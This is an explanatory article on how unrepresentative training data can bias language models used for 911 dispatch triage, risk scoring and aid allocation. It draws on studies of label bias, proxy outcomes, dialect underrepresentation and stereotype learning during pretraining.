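# Unrepresentative training data and bias in language-model threat assessment and resource allocation

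## How language models are used to score threats and share out help

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and people use it by giving it written instructions. Emergency services, hospitals, police forces and aid agencies have to decide whose call gets a patrol car first, which patient can wait, who is likely to hurt someone, and which household gets money when there is not enough for all that qualify. Researchers have been testing language models on these decisions for several years, and some public bodies now use AI for parts of them. A *language-model decision system* is an arrangement in which a language model reads a case and returns a label, score, ranking or share that affects what someone receives or undergoes.

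These models learn from text and records that people wrote for other purposes. Those data are *unrepresentative* when their cases, labels or associations differ systematically from the population or quantity that the system has to judge. A model that learned from them may overrate the threat that some groups pose or underrate what they need. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it treats groups differently by changing the name or description in a case, rerunning it and comparing the answers. A difference in the answers does not prove that the training data caused it, and that is much harder to show because outsiders can seldom inspect the data.

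### One call, from speech to patrol car

Suppose someone dials 911, the emergency number in the United States, to report a drunk man harassing people outside a bar. Transform911's *Emergency Communications Center Operations*, a chapter of a report on reforming the 911 system, describes what usually happens next. The call goes to the nearest answering point, where a call-taker asks what is happening and judges how urgent it is. The call-taker then resolves the matter by phone, refers the caller to a specialist such as a mental-health clinician, or passes the call to police, fire or ambulance dispatch. A dispatcher sends responders to the scene and tells them what to expect. Software was part of this process long before language models. In Arlington, Texas, the dispatch system assigns a priority based on the type of call the call-taker enters, and further details from the caller can change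 it, according to the city's *What happens when you call 911?*.

A language model would sit in the middle of that chain. Speech-recognition software transcribes the call, and a program puts the transcript inside a *prompt*, the text that tells the model what to do. The model returns a priority. A dispatcher sees the priority and sends a unit or holds the call. For police emergencies, this complete system is still a research design. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proposed and evaluated AI classification of police calls, and that AI triage of *non-emergency* calls is already used in the United States.

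People still make several of the decisions. The call-taker can overrule a suggested priority, the dispatcher picks the unit, and the officer chooses what to do on arrival. When an assistant answers the phone by itself, it replaces the call-taker, and no person hears the caller unless something triggers a transfer.

Evidence from human-run dispatch suggests that people who handle a case later may not correct an earlier label. In an analysis of the call behind the Henry Louis Gates Jr. case, Gillooly divided the call-taker's appraisal of risk into extracting information from the caller, interpreting it and classifying it. Gillooly's later study, summarised by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), covered more than 20,000 calls to one dispatch centre in southeast Michigan and sorted 31 call-takers by how readily they marked the same types of call as high priority. When one of the more alarmist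 call-takers had classified a mental-health call, police at the scene were six times more likely to code it as high priority themselves. For assault calls, they were twice as likely.

The type of call, the season and the neighbourhood did not predict whether an alarmist call-taker had handled the call, so the gap is unlikely to come from alarmist staff getting worse calls. The study looked only at human labels, so it doesn't show whether officers rely as heavily on a label from a machine. But the Michigan result is a reason to care about the label even when a person makes the final decision.

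### How a model comes to return an answer

Faults can enter a model's behaviour at several stages. In *pretraining*, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting missing or following words in a vast body of text. Nobody labels this text with right answers. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model to follow instructions, typically using examples of good replies and judgements about which of two replies is better. *Fine-tuning* is further training on examples of one task; for dispatch, these might be old call transcripts with the priorities that call-takers gave them. Prompts are written after this training and do not change the model's internal numbers.

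Any argument about a tool's data depends on which of these layers the tool relies on. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, expect most police tools in England and Wales to run on general commercial models, and note that fine-tuning for policing is rare. Guey and colleagues warn that systems trained on historical dispatch records would inherit the bias that others have documented in human dispatch. That warning is fair for fine-tuned systems, but it explains little about the eleven models in their own experiment, which were general models working from a prompt. If those models treat groups differently, the more likely sources are the general text used in pretraining and the judgements used in post-training.

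The experiment shows in detail how a model returns a *label*. The prompt casts the model as an assistant to a 911 centre and defines five priority levels, adapted from a scale that American dispatchers use. OMEGA means that no officer is needed and a telephone report is enough. ALPHA is routine follow-up, and BRAVO covers past crimes and possible dangers that nobody witnessed. DELTA means that officers must go at once, and ECHO means that the danger calls for specialised personnel. The prompt includes the transcript and instructs the model to judge only by the incident and to reply with one of the five words and nothing else. Some models wrote explanatory prose anyway, and a second model had to extract the intended level from ambiguous replies, so even a one-word label can need interpretation before a dispatcher could use it.

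A *score* is a number, such as a risk of violence from 0 to 100. The model may write the number out, or software may use the probability the model assigns to a word like "high". The model produces a written 70 the same way it produces any other text, even though it looks like a measurement. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether seven in ten such cases turn out violent.

A *ranking* puts cases in order, so a person's place depends on who else is in the queue. A *share* divides a fixed amount, so giving one household more leaves less for another. Labeled cases also compete in practice. The five levels allow every call to be a DELTA, but a city has a limited number of patrol cars, so each call that moves up makes others wait.

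### Two errors, and two kinds of harm

Dispatchers have two terms for misjudging urgency. Transform911 defines over-triage as sending a responder when none is necessary, and under-triage as underestimating the urgency and risk of an event. To assess bias, one also has to ask whom the error concerns. A system can overestimate the danger posed by suspects, offenders and bystanders whom somebody finds suspicious, or underestimate the needs of patients, victims and applicants for aid.

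A single priority scale combines threat and need. In one set of test calls, Guey and colleagues had the caller either describe the suspect as a Black man or give no racial description. If the priority rises with the description, and nothing else in the call has changed, the model has rated the same conduct as more threatening. In another call, the caller overheard screaming and saw bruises on a neighbour the next day. If the model assigned a lower priority when the bruised neighbour was a man, it would be underrating his need. Both results would appear in a table as a change in priority level, so a reader could not tell from the number alone whether the model had misjudged threat or need. One change can also affect more than one person, since a higher priority may send armed officers towards an innocent man while bringing faster help to the frightened caller.

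Overrating and underrating risk also cause different harms. In Calder and colleagues' example of an offender awaiting sentence, an assessment that is too high can lead to prison for someone who should not be there, with consequences for the family, and one that is too low can lead to the release of someone who should be in prison. The Council on Criminal Justice points out that a call-taker who habitually overrates risk may prime officers to use force, while one who underrates it may leave them without precautions they needed. A department could reduce either error by shifting every rating up or down, but the other error would increase. A low rate of over-triage therefore does not show that a system is good unless the amount of danger it misses is also known.

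Both errors change what people get. Fairness researchers call the resulting damage *allocation harm*, which occurs when a group receives less help, or more coercion, than its circumstances warrant. *Representational harm* occurs when a system's output demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not any decision changes. The policing examples in Calder and colleagues include both kinds. A model that learned from victim-blaming text may write a report in the same language, which demeans the victim even if the case proceeds exactly as it would have otherwise. A model that fills in a risk form and gives higher scores to offenders with a certain protected characteristic causes allocation harm, even if its wording is polite.

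The line between describing a case and deciding it is less clear in practice than in definition. Calder and colleagues also mention research that found that the emphasis in summaries of health care records changed with the subject's gender. When a busy nurse or officer reads the summary instead of the record, that emphasis can determine who waits. Older scoring tools returned only a number, so there was far less room for emphasis to influence the decision.

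### How far use has gone

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported the results of a trade survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals on AI in public safety. The survey found that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff.

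The 42% figure combines three stages, so a centre that is only considering a purchase counts the same as one already using AI on its lines. "AI" in this field also covers much more than language models. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), an overview from the US cybersecurity agency, uses the term for live transcription, translation, keyword alerts, gunshot detectors, wildfire sensors and voice assistants. Jefferson County, Colorado, has had an AI assistant since December 2022, and up to 40% of calls to its administrative lines now go through it. Because the assistant launched within weeks of ChatGPT's release, it is unlikely to have begun as a large language model, though it may use one now.

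If speech recognition software mistranscribes a caller's dialect, the language model then assesses the call from an inaccurate transcript. Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript, but Calder and colleagues cite evidence that this can add new errors if the model hasn't been fine-tuned for the task.

Most documented live use is peripheral to emergency work, such as handling non-emergency calls. In San Diego County, a voice agent went live on 6 March 2026 to answer and route these calls, Government Technology reported. The county gets up to 400,000 of them a year, and trained staff still answer 911. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a fact sheet from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, includes figures supplied by Monterey County, California. In April 2024 the county's AI system received 9,635 calls and resolved 2,920 of them, about 30%, as non-emergencies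 or requests for information, without a call-taker. Because this figure counts calls closed, it would include any real emergency that the system mistook for a routine query and closed.

New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls, though for less than the first headlines suggested. According to the corrected account in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), the tool is used only when responders already know of a car crash, every operator is busy, and the new call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that accident. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, puts the caller back in the queue for a human. A caller who says yes hears that help has been notified, and may hang up unless they were involved or know something more. The local 911 district stressed that this is "a very narrow category" of calls,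 according to *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026). The design also limits the damage from poor speech recognition, since a caller whose "yes" the software misses waits longer but stays in the queue. The tool does not rate how dangerous anyone is. Seattle's fire department seems to have taken AI further into emergency work. It began using AI on live 911 medical calls in 2023, after a 2019 memo had warned of bias, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026).

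News coverage tends to blur the difference between trials and systems in full use. When Norcross interviewed the head of a large Oregon dispatch centre for *Have a non-emergency?* (2026), the centre was a month into testing an assistant called Ava on six non-emergency lines, with a decision on full use due after June. Ava was handling 60.7% of calls against a target of 40%. It transfers a call to a person if the caller says "dispatcher" three times or if it detects a gunshot. The centre was testing Ava because callers had been waiting up to 25 minutes. Staff shortages are widespread, and Guey and colleagues cite a survey of 774 American centres in which one dispatch post in four was vacant between 2019 and 2022. Rules are following more slowly. According to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*, the professional association announced a working group in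 October 2025 to write a standard for AI in these centres.

Calder and colleagues list 15 tasks that British police forces could plausibly give to language models within five years, many of them already at the trial or proof-of-concept stage. Most are clerical, such as summarising reports or drafting witness statements, but one is threat scoring: filling in a domestic-abuse risk assessment from an interview. Police can also use language models in threat assessment without procuring them. In 2025 West Midlands Police took part in a decision to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match, and some of the intelligence behind the decision was wrong. The chief constable later wrote that an erroneous result about an earlier match had come from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, when the force had believed it came from a Google search. This factual error is not evidence of a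 skew against any group, but it shows that a count of official deployments will miss some uses of language models.

The best-known scoring tools in social services are older statistical models, such as the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in 2016 to score reports of child abuse and neglect. It is less clear how widely language models are used in that work. In medicine, most of the evidence comes from evaluations in which researchers give models past or invented cases and compare their answers with those of clinicians. *DispatchMAS* (2025), a paper on AI agents for ambulance dispatch, reviews such work and reports moderate to strong agreement between language models and paramedics on triage. Agreement with paramedics is a reasonable first test of competence, but it is weak evidence about bias, because a model that had learned the paramedics' biases would also score well.

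## What makes training data unrepresentative

Whether training data are representative depends on what a system has to judge and whose cases it will judge. Ambulance records, for example, can be a good guide to what paramedics decide but not to what their patients needed. Calling data "representative" doesn't specify the task or the cases. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) points out that researchers may call a subset representative because it resembles the dataset they drew it from, regardless of how well that dataset reflects the outside world.

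A usable definition has to name a target, meaning the cases the system will meet and the quantity it must judge in them. For a 911 call, let *x* be the words of the transcript, *g* the caller's group, and *y* whether the call is a real emergency. The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *g*, *y*) gives how often each combination of the three occurs. Training data represent the target if this distribution is the same in the data as in use. It splits into three parts:

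*P*(*x*, *g*, *y*) = *P*(*g*) × *P*(*x* | *g*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *P*(*g*) is each group's share of the cases, *P*(*x* | *g*) is the mix of cases in which the group appears, and *P*(*y* | *x*, *g*) is how often the outcome is true for a given kind of case in that group. The data can differ from the target in any of these. The recorded outcome may also not be *y*. IBM's *Unrepresentative data risk for AI* (2025) includes both problems in its definition: the data may not reflect the underlying population, or may not measure the thing of interest.

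Evidence that training data represent one population is not evidence that they represent another. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of data that represent Boston but may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Dispatch centres that use a general language model usually have this problem, because the developer collected the pretraining text without any dispatch centre in mind and the centre seldom knows how many of its callers had real emergencies.

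### Too few cases, or the wrong labels

Suresh and Guttag open with a hypothetical example of two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the retrained model improves. Her co-worker trains a model on human ratings of job candidates and finds that it rates few women as suitable. He adds many more women, rated in the same way, but the model does not improve. The researcher had too few cases from one group, while her co-worker had enough cases but his ratings were skewed against women, and the ratings he added had the same skew.

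The pair introduces a taxonomy of seven sources of harm, three of which arise in the data. *Historical bias* comes from the state of the world, even when the data record it perfectly. *Representation bias* comes from sampling too little of some part of the population, and *measurement bias* from recording features or outcomes badly. The remaining four arise after the data exist:

- *aggregation bias*, from fitting one model to groups that need different ones;
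- *learning bias*, from training choices that widen gaps in performance;
- *evaluation bias*, from testing on unrepresentative cases;
- *deployment bias*, from using a model for something other than its intended task.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, uses two functions to explain why the colleagues got different results. The function *s* selects which cases enter the dataset, and *t* turns each true outcome into a recorded one. Collecting more cases changes *s* but not *t*, so it can fix a shortage of cases but not a faulty measurement.

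A group can also be too small in data that match the population exactly. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a perfectly proportional sample of them will include 5% who are pregnant, and a model may still have too few examples to learn from. Such a sample is representative under the definition above, but it fails another test that statisticians use, which is whether a sample covers every relevant subgroup well, even if that means oversampling some of them. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin-cancer detection, distinguishes this kind of coverage from matching the population's frequencies.

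*Label bias* is error in the recorded outcomes that differs between groups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) formally defines it as a systematic mismatch between the recorded and ideal labels, where the relationship between the two depends on the group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how this happens in hospitals. Developers often train models on the results of tests that clinicians ordered, and count untested patients as not having the condition. If clinicians test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick patients enter the data as healthy.

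### Two districts with the same danger

A small example shows why a better model doesn't solve this. Two districts each produce 10,000 calls, of which 100 are real emergencies. The first district's records mark all 100 as emergencies. The second district's records mark 60 and list the other 40 as routine. Neither district marks a routine call as an emergency. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of real emergencies that the records capture:

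- First district: 1.0% × 1.00 = 1.0%
- Second district: 1.0% × 0.60 = 0.6%

A model that fits these records perfectly will give the two districts average scores of 1.0% and 0.6%, although their calls are equally likely to be emergencies. Both scores would look correct in a test on other calls from the same archive, because the same 40% of emergencies would be missing there too.

Adding more records of the same kind narrows the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it. With 10,000 calls from the second district, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.45% to 0.75%. With a million, it runs from about 0.585% to 0.615%, so the true figure of 1.0% looks even less plausible. Counting each of the district's calls twice leaves the estimate at 0.6%, or 120 emergencies in 20,000 calls. Correcting it would require finding the 40 missing emergencies from outside the archive, for instance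 by following up a random sample of the calls marked routine.

If both districts had lost 40 emergencies, both scores would be too low but equal. Poor labels are therefore not always biased. The differences between call-takers in Gillooly's Michigan study, *Lights and Sirens*, make the labels inconsistent, but they count as label bias only if the errors affect one group more than another.

Extra information about each case can make predictions worse. If the model could not tell the two districts apart, it would score both at 0.8%, the rate in the pooled records. The first district's score would then also be too low, but the average squared error would fall by half. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives the general conditions under which adding a feature makes predictions of the true outcome less accurate, and argues that label bias affects virtually every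 real deployment.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that used age, body-mass index, and race or ethnicity to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a patient with diabetes. Measured against blood tests as well as diagnoses, its scores were too low for every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race or ethnicity could not correct for the cases doctors had missed, because the model was trained to predict diagnoses.

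To test how much each fault matters in practice, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately introduced faults into seven standard datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered records. Among people who merited the favourable outcome, they measured how much more often a model recognised those in the advantaged group than those in the disadvantaged group. In a dataset of American incomes, the gap between men and women started at 0.08. Deleting 80% of the women from the training data raised it only to 0.09, while deleting all of them raised it to 0.21. Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners also raised it to 0.21.

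False labels tended to do the most damage when a person's other features revealed their group. Text often contains such features, since a name, street or dialect can identify a caller's group even when nobody states it.

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when a fifth of a group's favourable labels are wrong, leaving the group out altogether may be better for it. The evidence is weak, because omission narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons but by more than the standard deviation across repeated runs in only one. The experiments used classifiers for tables and medical images, not language models. They probably also understate the harm from missing data where a group's speech or symptoms are unusual, because a model can then apply less of what it learns from other people.

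### Cost in place of illness

Records can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing, unlike those in the two districts, which measured the right thing inaccurately. The standard example predates the use of language models for triage. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict what each patient would cost.

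The study compared 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, but at the 97th percentile of its scores, where patients qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that may include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors.

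The score predicted cost well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. Many papers call this label bias too, but it is useful to distinguish it from errors in the labels, because the cost records were accurate. Cleaning the records would not have fixed the problem, so the developer had to predict something other than cost.

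Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the distortion in two ways. They first simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the cut-off when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second comparison is the better guide to what a different label could achieve in practice, because the simulation relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance.

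Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they did little to correct the scores. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### Common in the data, but only in some contexts

Training data can misrepresent a group even when it mentions the group often and every statement about it is accurate. Suppose two towns each appear in 1,000 news articles, but 600 of the articles about the first town are crime reports, compared with 60 for the second. Counting mentions would not reveal this difference, which is in *P*(*x* | *g*), the mix of contexts in which each town appears. A model that learns which words occur together will associate the first town with crime far more strongly than the second, even if their crime rates are similar. Adding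 another thousand crime reports about the first town would strengthen the association.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched the captions of a large image collection for 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with those words 57% more often than their share of the images would predict, and White and East Asian people 22% less often. The comparison did not account for each group's share of real offences, so it shows that crime-related words are unevenly distributed across groups but not that the distribution is inaccurate. Some of the excess for men, for example, may reflect the fact that men commit most violent crime. The collection is used to train image models, so it is indirect evidence about the text that language models learn from.

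Dialect is the better-documented case for text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use, in 12 openly available pretraining collections. It made up 0.007% of documents in one web collection and 0.18% in the collection with the most. These shares are rough estimates. The software that identified the dialect was built on Twitter posts, and native speakers who checked a sample of the texts it flagged found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

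Even where the dialect was present, much of it was a poor record of how people talk. In C4, a filtered web collection, about 12% of the flagged documents overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics. Of the texts that the checkers agreed contained the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by humans, and others came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The checkers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another no better than chance on that question.

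Developers use automatic filters to remove low-quality text before training, which worsens the shortage of African American Language. Of 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to discard African American Language than mainstream White English. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of ordinary conversation in the dialect than lyrics or social-media posts, but few such transcripts are online. Someone who calls 911 about a relative's stroke speaks in this everyday register, which the training collections contain least of. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same gap.

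Training data can tie even a majority group's name too closely to the history of one region. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) tested English models for bias against religious identities in the United States and Britain. "Catholic", "Protestant" and "Christian" were among the identities that fared worst, although they describe dominant groups. The paper suggests that this is because Wikipedia often uses some of these words when discussing the conflict between England and Ireland. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require an analysis of the articles. If it is right, text about that conflict has affected how models treat Christians in the United States.

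### What a dispatch archive contains

A city that fine-tuned a model for dispatch would probably use its own past calls, labelled with the codes its staff assigned. In a preliminary draft, *Coding Bias*, Pandey (2024) tested whether such codes vary with race in Columbus, Ohio. Pandey selected 158,753 calls that potentially involved a gun from records of 5.4 million calls from 2015 to 2023. Call-takers' notes often included a short description of the person involved, such as "m/w" for a white man. Pandey extracted the race and deleted it from the notes.

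A language model then converted each note into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program sorted the notes into 275 clusters of similar calls. Pandey compared the codes for white and non-white people within the same cluster, police precinct and year.

Dispatch staff coded 28.4% of domestic conflicts involving a white person as "person with a gun". The rate was 9.6 percentage points higher, or about a third more, for a non-white person in a similar call. In behavioural-health crises, the rate was 21.3% for white people and 6.2 points higher for non-white people. For other gun-related calls, the relative difference was 3.7%. The code affects who arrives. "Person with a gun" requires at least two officers, one of them trained with a rifle or shotgun, plus a sergeant and a helicopter. "Suicide attempt" requires two officers, one of them with crisis training.

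The domestic result stayed between 8.6 and 8.9 points when Pandey compared smaller districts and allowed for the shift or the first employee to handle the call. The notes are less reliable, since the call-takers whose judgement is in question also wrote them. If they described the same conduct in more alarming words when the person was not white, the method would have grouped those calls with more serious ones and missed part of the bias. If calls within a cluster still differed in real danger, and that danger varied with race, the method would have overstated the bias. Many calls also had no race recorded.

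A model trained on these codes would learn from decisions that staff made in seconds. In ASU News' *911 operators' role often undervalued, researchers find* (2025), Joseph Schafer, who studied American dispatch work, described staff as having "limited, incomplete, inaccurate and shifting information". If similar calls in Columbus did warrant the same code, the archive has label bias, and collecting another nine years of calls would add more biased labels.

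Emergency calls are also a selected sample, because they include only what people chose to report. *The Police or the Public?* combined more than 22 million 911 records with over 400,000 police stops. In New York and Seattle, Black and Hispanic people whom callers reported were more likely to face police action than reported white people. In New Orleans, they were less likely to. One possible reason is that callers there report minority residents on weaker grounds. Such records could make the police look lenient towards people whom the public over-reports.

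### A complete and accurate archive of unfair decisions

Suppose a city has kept a record of every emergency call for twenty years and accurately recorded the priority dispatchers assigned to each one. The dispatchers consistently gave one district lower priorities than another for the same emergencies. Are the data representative?

The city's dispatch records are representative if the model is meant to predict what dispatchers would decide, and a model trained on them would predict unfair decisions very well. But if the model is meant to predict how urgently each caller needed help, the records are unrepresentative, because past decisions are then a proxy for urgency, much as cost was for illness, and a worse proxy for one district than for the other. Even a complete archive doesn't solve this problem, since it records decisions rather than urgency.

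The definition is less helpful when the archive records outcomes accurately. One district may really have more violent calls because the city neglected its housing and schools for decades, and the records may capture this exactly. The data would then match the target in every part of the joint distribution and so be representative, but a model that sends more armed officers there could still compound the harm of that neglect. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. An earlier version of their paper illustrates it with image searches for "CEO". Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an accurate sample of chief executives would have shown few women, but Google changed its results to show more.

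*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist. The data alone cannot show whether a dependence should exist. Two people could study the same complete, correctly labeled archive and disagree about whether it is biased, because only one of them thinks the recorded differences are a legitimate basis for decisions. Whether scores may reflect real differences in base rates is a dispute about fairness rather than sampling, so an engineer could not resolve it by looking for missing calls or wrong labels.

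## How skewed data become skewed judgements

A skew in training data affects a caller only if a model learns it and applies it to the call. During pretraining, a model can learn to associate a group's name with threatening words. It can also misread people whose way of speaking was rare in its training text, or react to a dialect when nobody has mentioned race. Fine-tuning can teach it to copy past decisions, and post-training can change what it openly writes about a group without changing how it scores the group's members. Several of these effects can influence the same call, so a difference in the final priority does not show which one caused it.

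### Associations between words

If crime words often follow a town's name in the pretraining text, the model learns to give those words a higher probability after the name.

A common measure of such a link is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). For two words *u* and *v*,

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [ *P*(*u*, *v*) / (*P*(*u*) × *P*(*v*)) ]

where *P*(*u*, *v*) is how often the words appear near each other, and *P*(*u*) and *P*(*v*) are how often each appears at all. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and it rises by one each time that frequency doubles. Take the two towns from the earlier example, and suppose that the word "crime" appears only in the crime reports, which make up 600 of the first town's 1,000 articles and 60 of the second's. The first town's PMI with "crime" is then higher by log₂(600/60), or about 3.3.

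The link helps a model predict the next word of a newspaper article, which is all that pretraining rewards. It becomes a problem when someone uses the model to assess a call from the first town.

### Why ambiguity matters

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why such a link could matter a great deal in one call and hardly at all in another. In its odds form:

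odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears when the threat is real than when it is not.

Suppose a model has in effect learned that 10% of calls about one group and 2% of calls about another involve a real threat. A caller reports a man looking into parked cars, and such a report is twice as likely when there is a real threat as when there isn't. For the first group, the odds of a threat rise from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 18%. For the second, they rise from 1/49 to 2/49, a probability of 4%. If the caller instead reports the man firing into a crowd, and that report is 10,000 times as likely when there is a real threat, the probability is over 99% for both groups.

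| Likelihood ratio | Learned rate 10% | Learned rate 2% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 2 | 18% | 4% | 14 |
| 21 | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |

The gap is widest at a ratio of 21. If a dispatch centre sends a car at once whenever the probability passes 50%, calls involving the first group need evidence with a ratio above 9, and calls involving the second need a ratio above 49. The group changes the response only for calls between those values, so an audit that used only shootings and noise complaints could miss the problem. In the dispatch experiment by Guey and colleagues, descriptions of the people involved mattered mainly in ambiguous calls.

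If the two groups' true rates are equal, the whole gap is error. If the true rates are 10% and 2%, the same arithmetic gives accurate probabilities, and any objection to using them has to be based on fairness.

This is an illustrative model, not an established account of how the network works. A language model may not store a rate for any group, and it may write "70" without following Bayes' rule.

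### When the associations appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied when models pick up stereotypes during training. They examined more than 780 *checkpoints*, copies of a model that developers save during training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two model families whose developers publish the training text. The largest model had 13 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

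The main test uses pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as known for being full of lazy people, and the other replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. The pairs come from two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs).

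In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score was 46% before any training, 55% after 10,000 steps, and 60% at the end of pretraining, after 1.9 million steps. The score rose steeply during the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining, while the model was also becoming competent at ordinary language tasks, and hardly moved after that.

To test whether the stereotypes came from the text, the researchers counted how often the words in each pair occur within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's training data. For the Italian pair, they subtracted the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". Before training, this difference did not predict which sentences a model favoured. From training step 2,000 onwards it did, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia and on both collections, even after allowing for sentence length and how common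 each word was. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model learns through the same process that makes it fluent. The timing and the correlation fit that explanation, but they don't rule out that the cause is some other feature of the text that correlates with the word counts.

Chance had a modest effect. Ten Pythia models that differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training text, scored within 4 percentage points of one another on CrowS-Pairs. The spread was 19 points for stereotypes about physical appearance, but CrowS-Pairs has only 72 such pairs, so a difference of 14 pairs accounts for the whole spread.

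The researchers also compared 25 models that shared a design and a training budget but learned from different *recipes*, or selections of text. Scores ran from 52% to 60% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59% to 64% on StereoSet. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both collections but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Removing a set of instruction examples called FLAN lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised its score for physical appearance. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated best raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one body of text and lowered it by 1.9 in another.

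Mixing two large collections, Dolma and DCLM, gave these scores:

| Share of DCLM in the mixture | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

Yahia and colleagues point to the StereoSet results, where the 75% mixture scored higher than either collection alone. The CrowS-Pairs scores were more regular and never fell as the share of DCLM grew. Some of the irregularity could be chance. The 95% interval around each score extends about two points either side, and changing only the seed moved the Pythia models' StereoSet scores by up to 2.9 points. A developer who averaged the results for the two sources would still have mispredicted the result for the 75% mixture.

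The biggest shift came from keeping only the 3% of DCLM documents that a classifier rated most educational. This lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 52.0%, but the StereoSet score only from 61.9% to 60.0%.

These scores are a rough measure of bias. An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, yet it favoured the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, so a score of 50% does not reliably indicate neutrality. Part of the preference may also have little to do with the group. When the researchers added noise to the words that name the group, between 29% and 85% of a pretrained model's average preference disappeared, depending on the model and the type of stereotype. Some of the remaining preference may only reflect that one phrase is more common than another, regardless of whom it describes, though the noise may also have left the group partly recognisable.

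### Groups with few examples

A shortage of examples can cause errors even without any stereotype. Training reduces the average error over all the text, and a dialect that makes up 0.18% of documents, the highest share that Deas and colleagues found for African American Language, contributes very little to that average. A model can therefore read the dialect badly with almost no effect on its overall performance.

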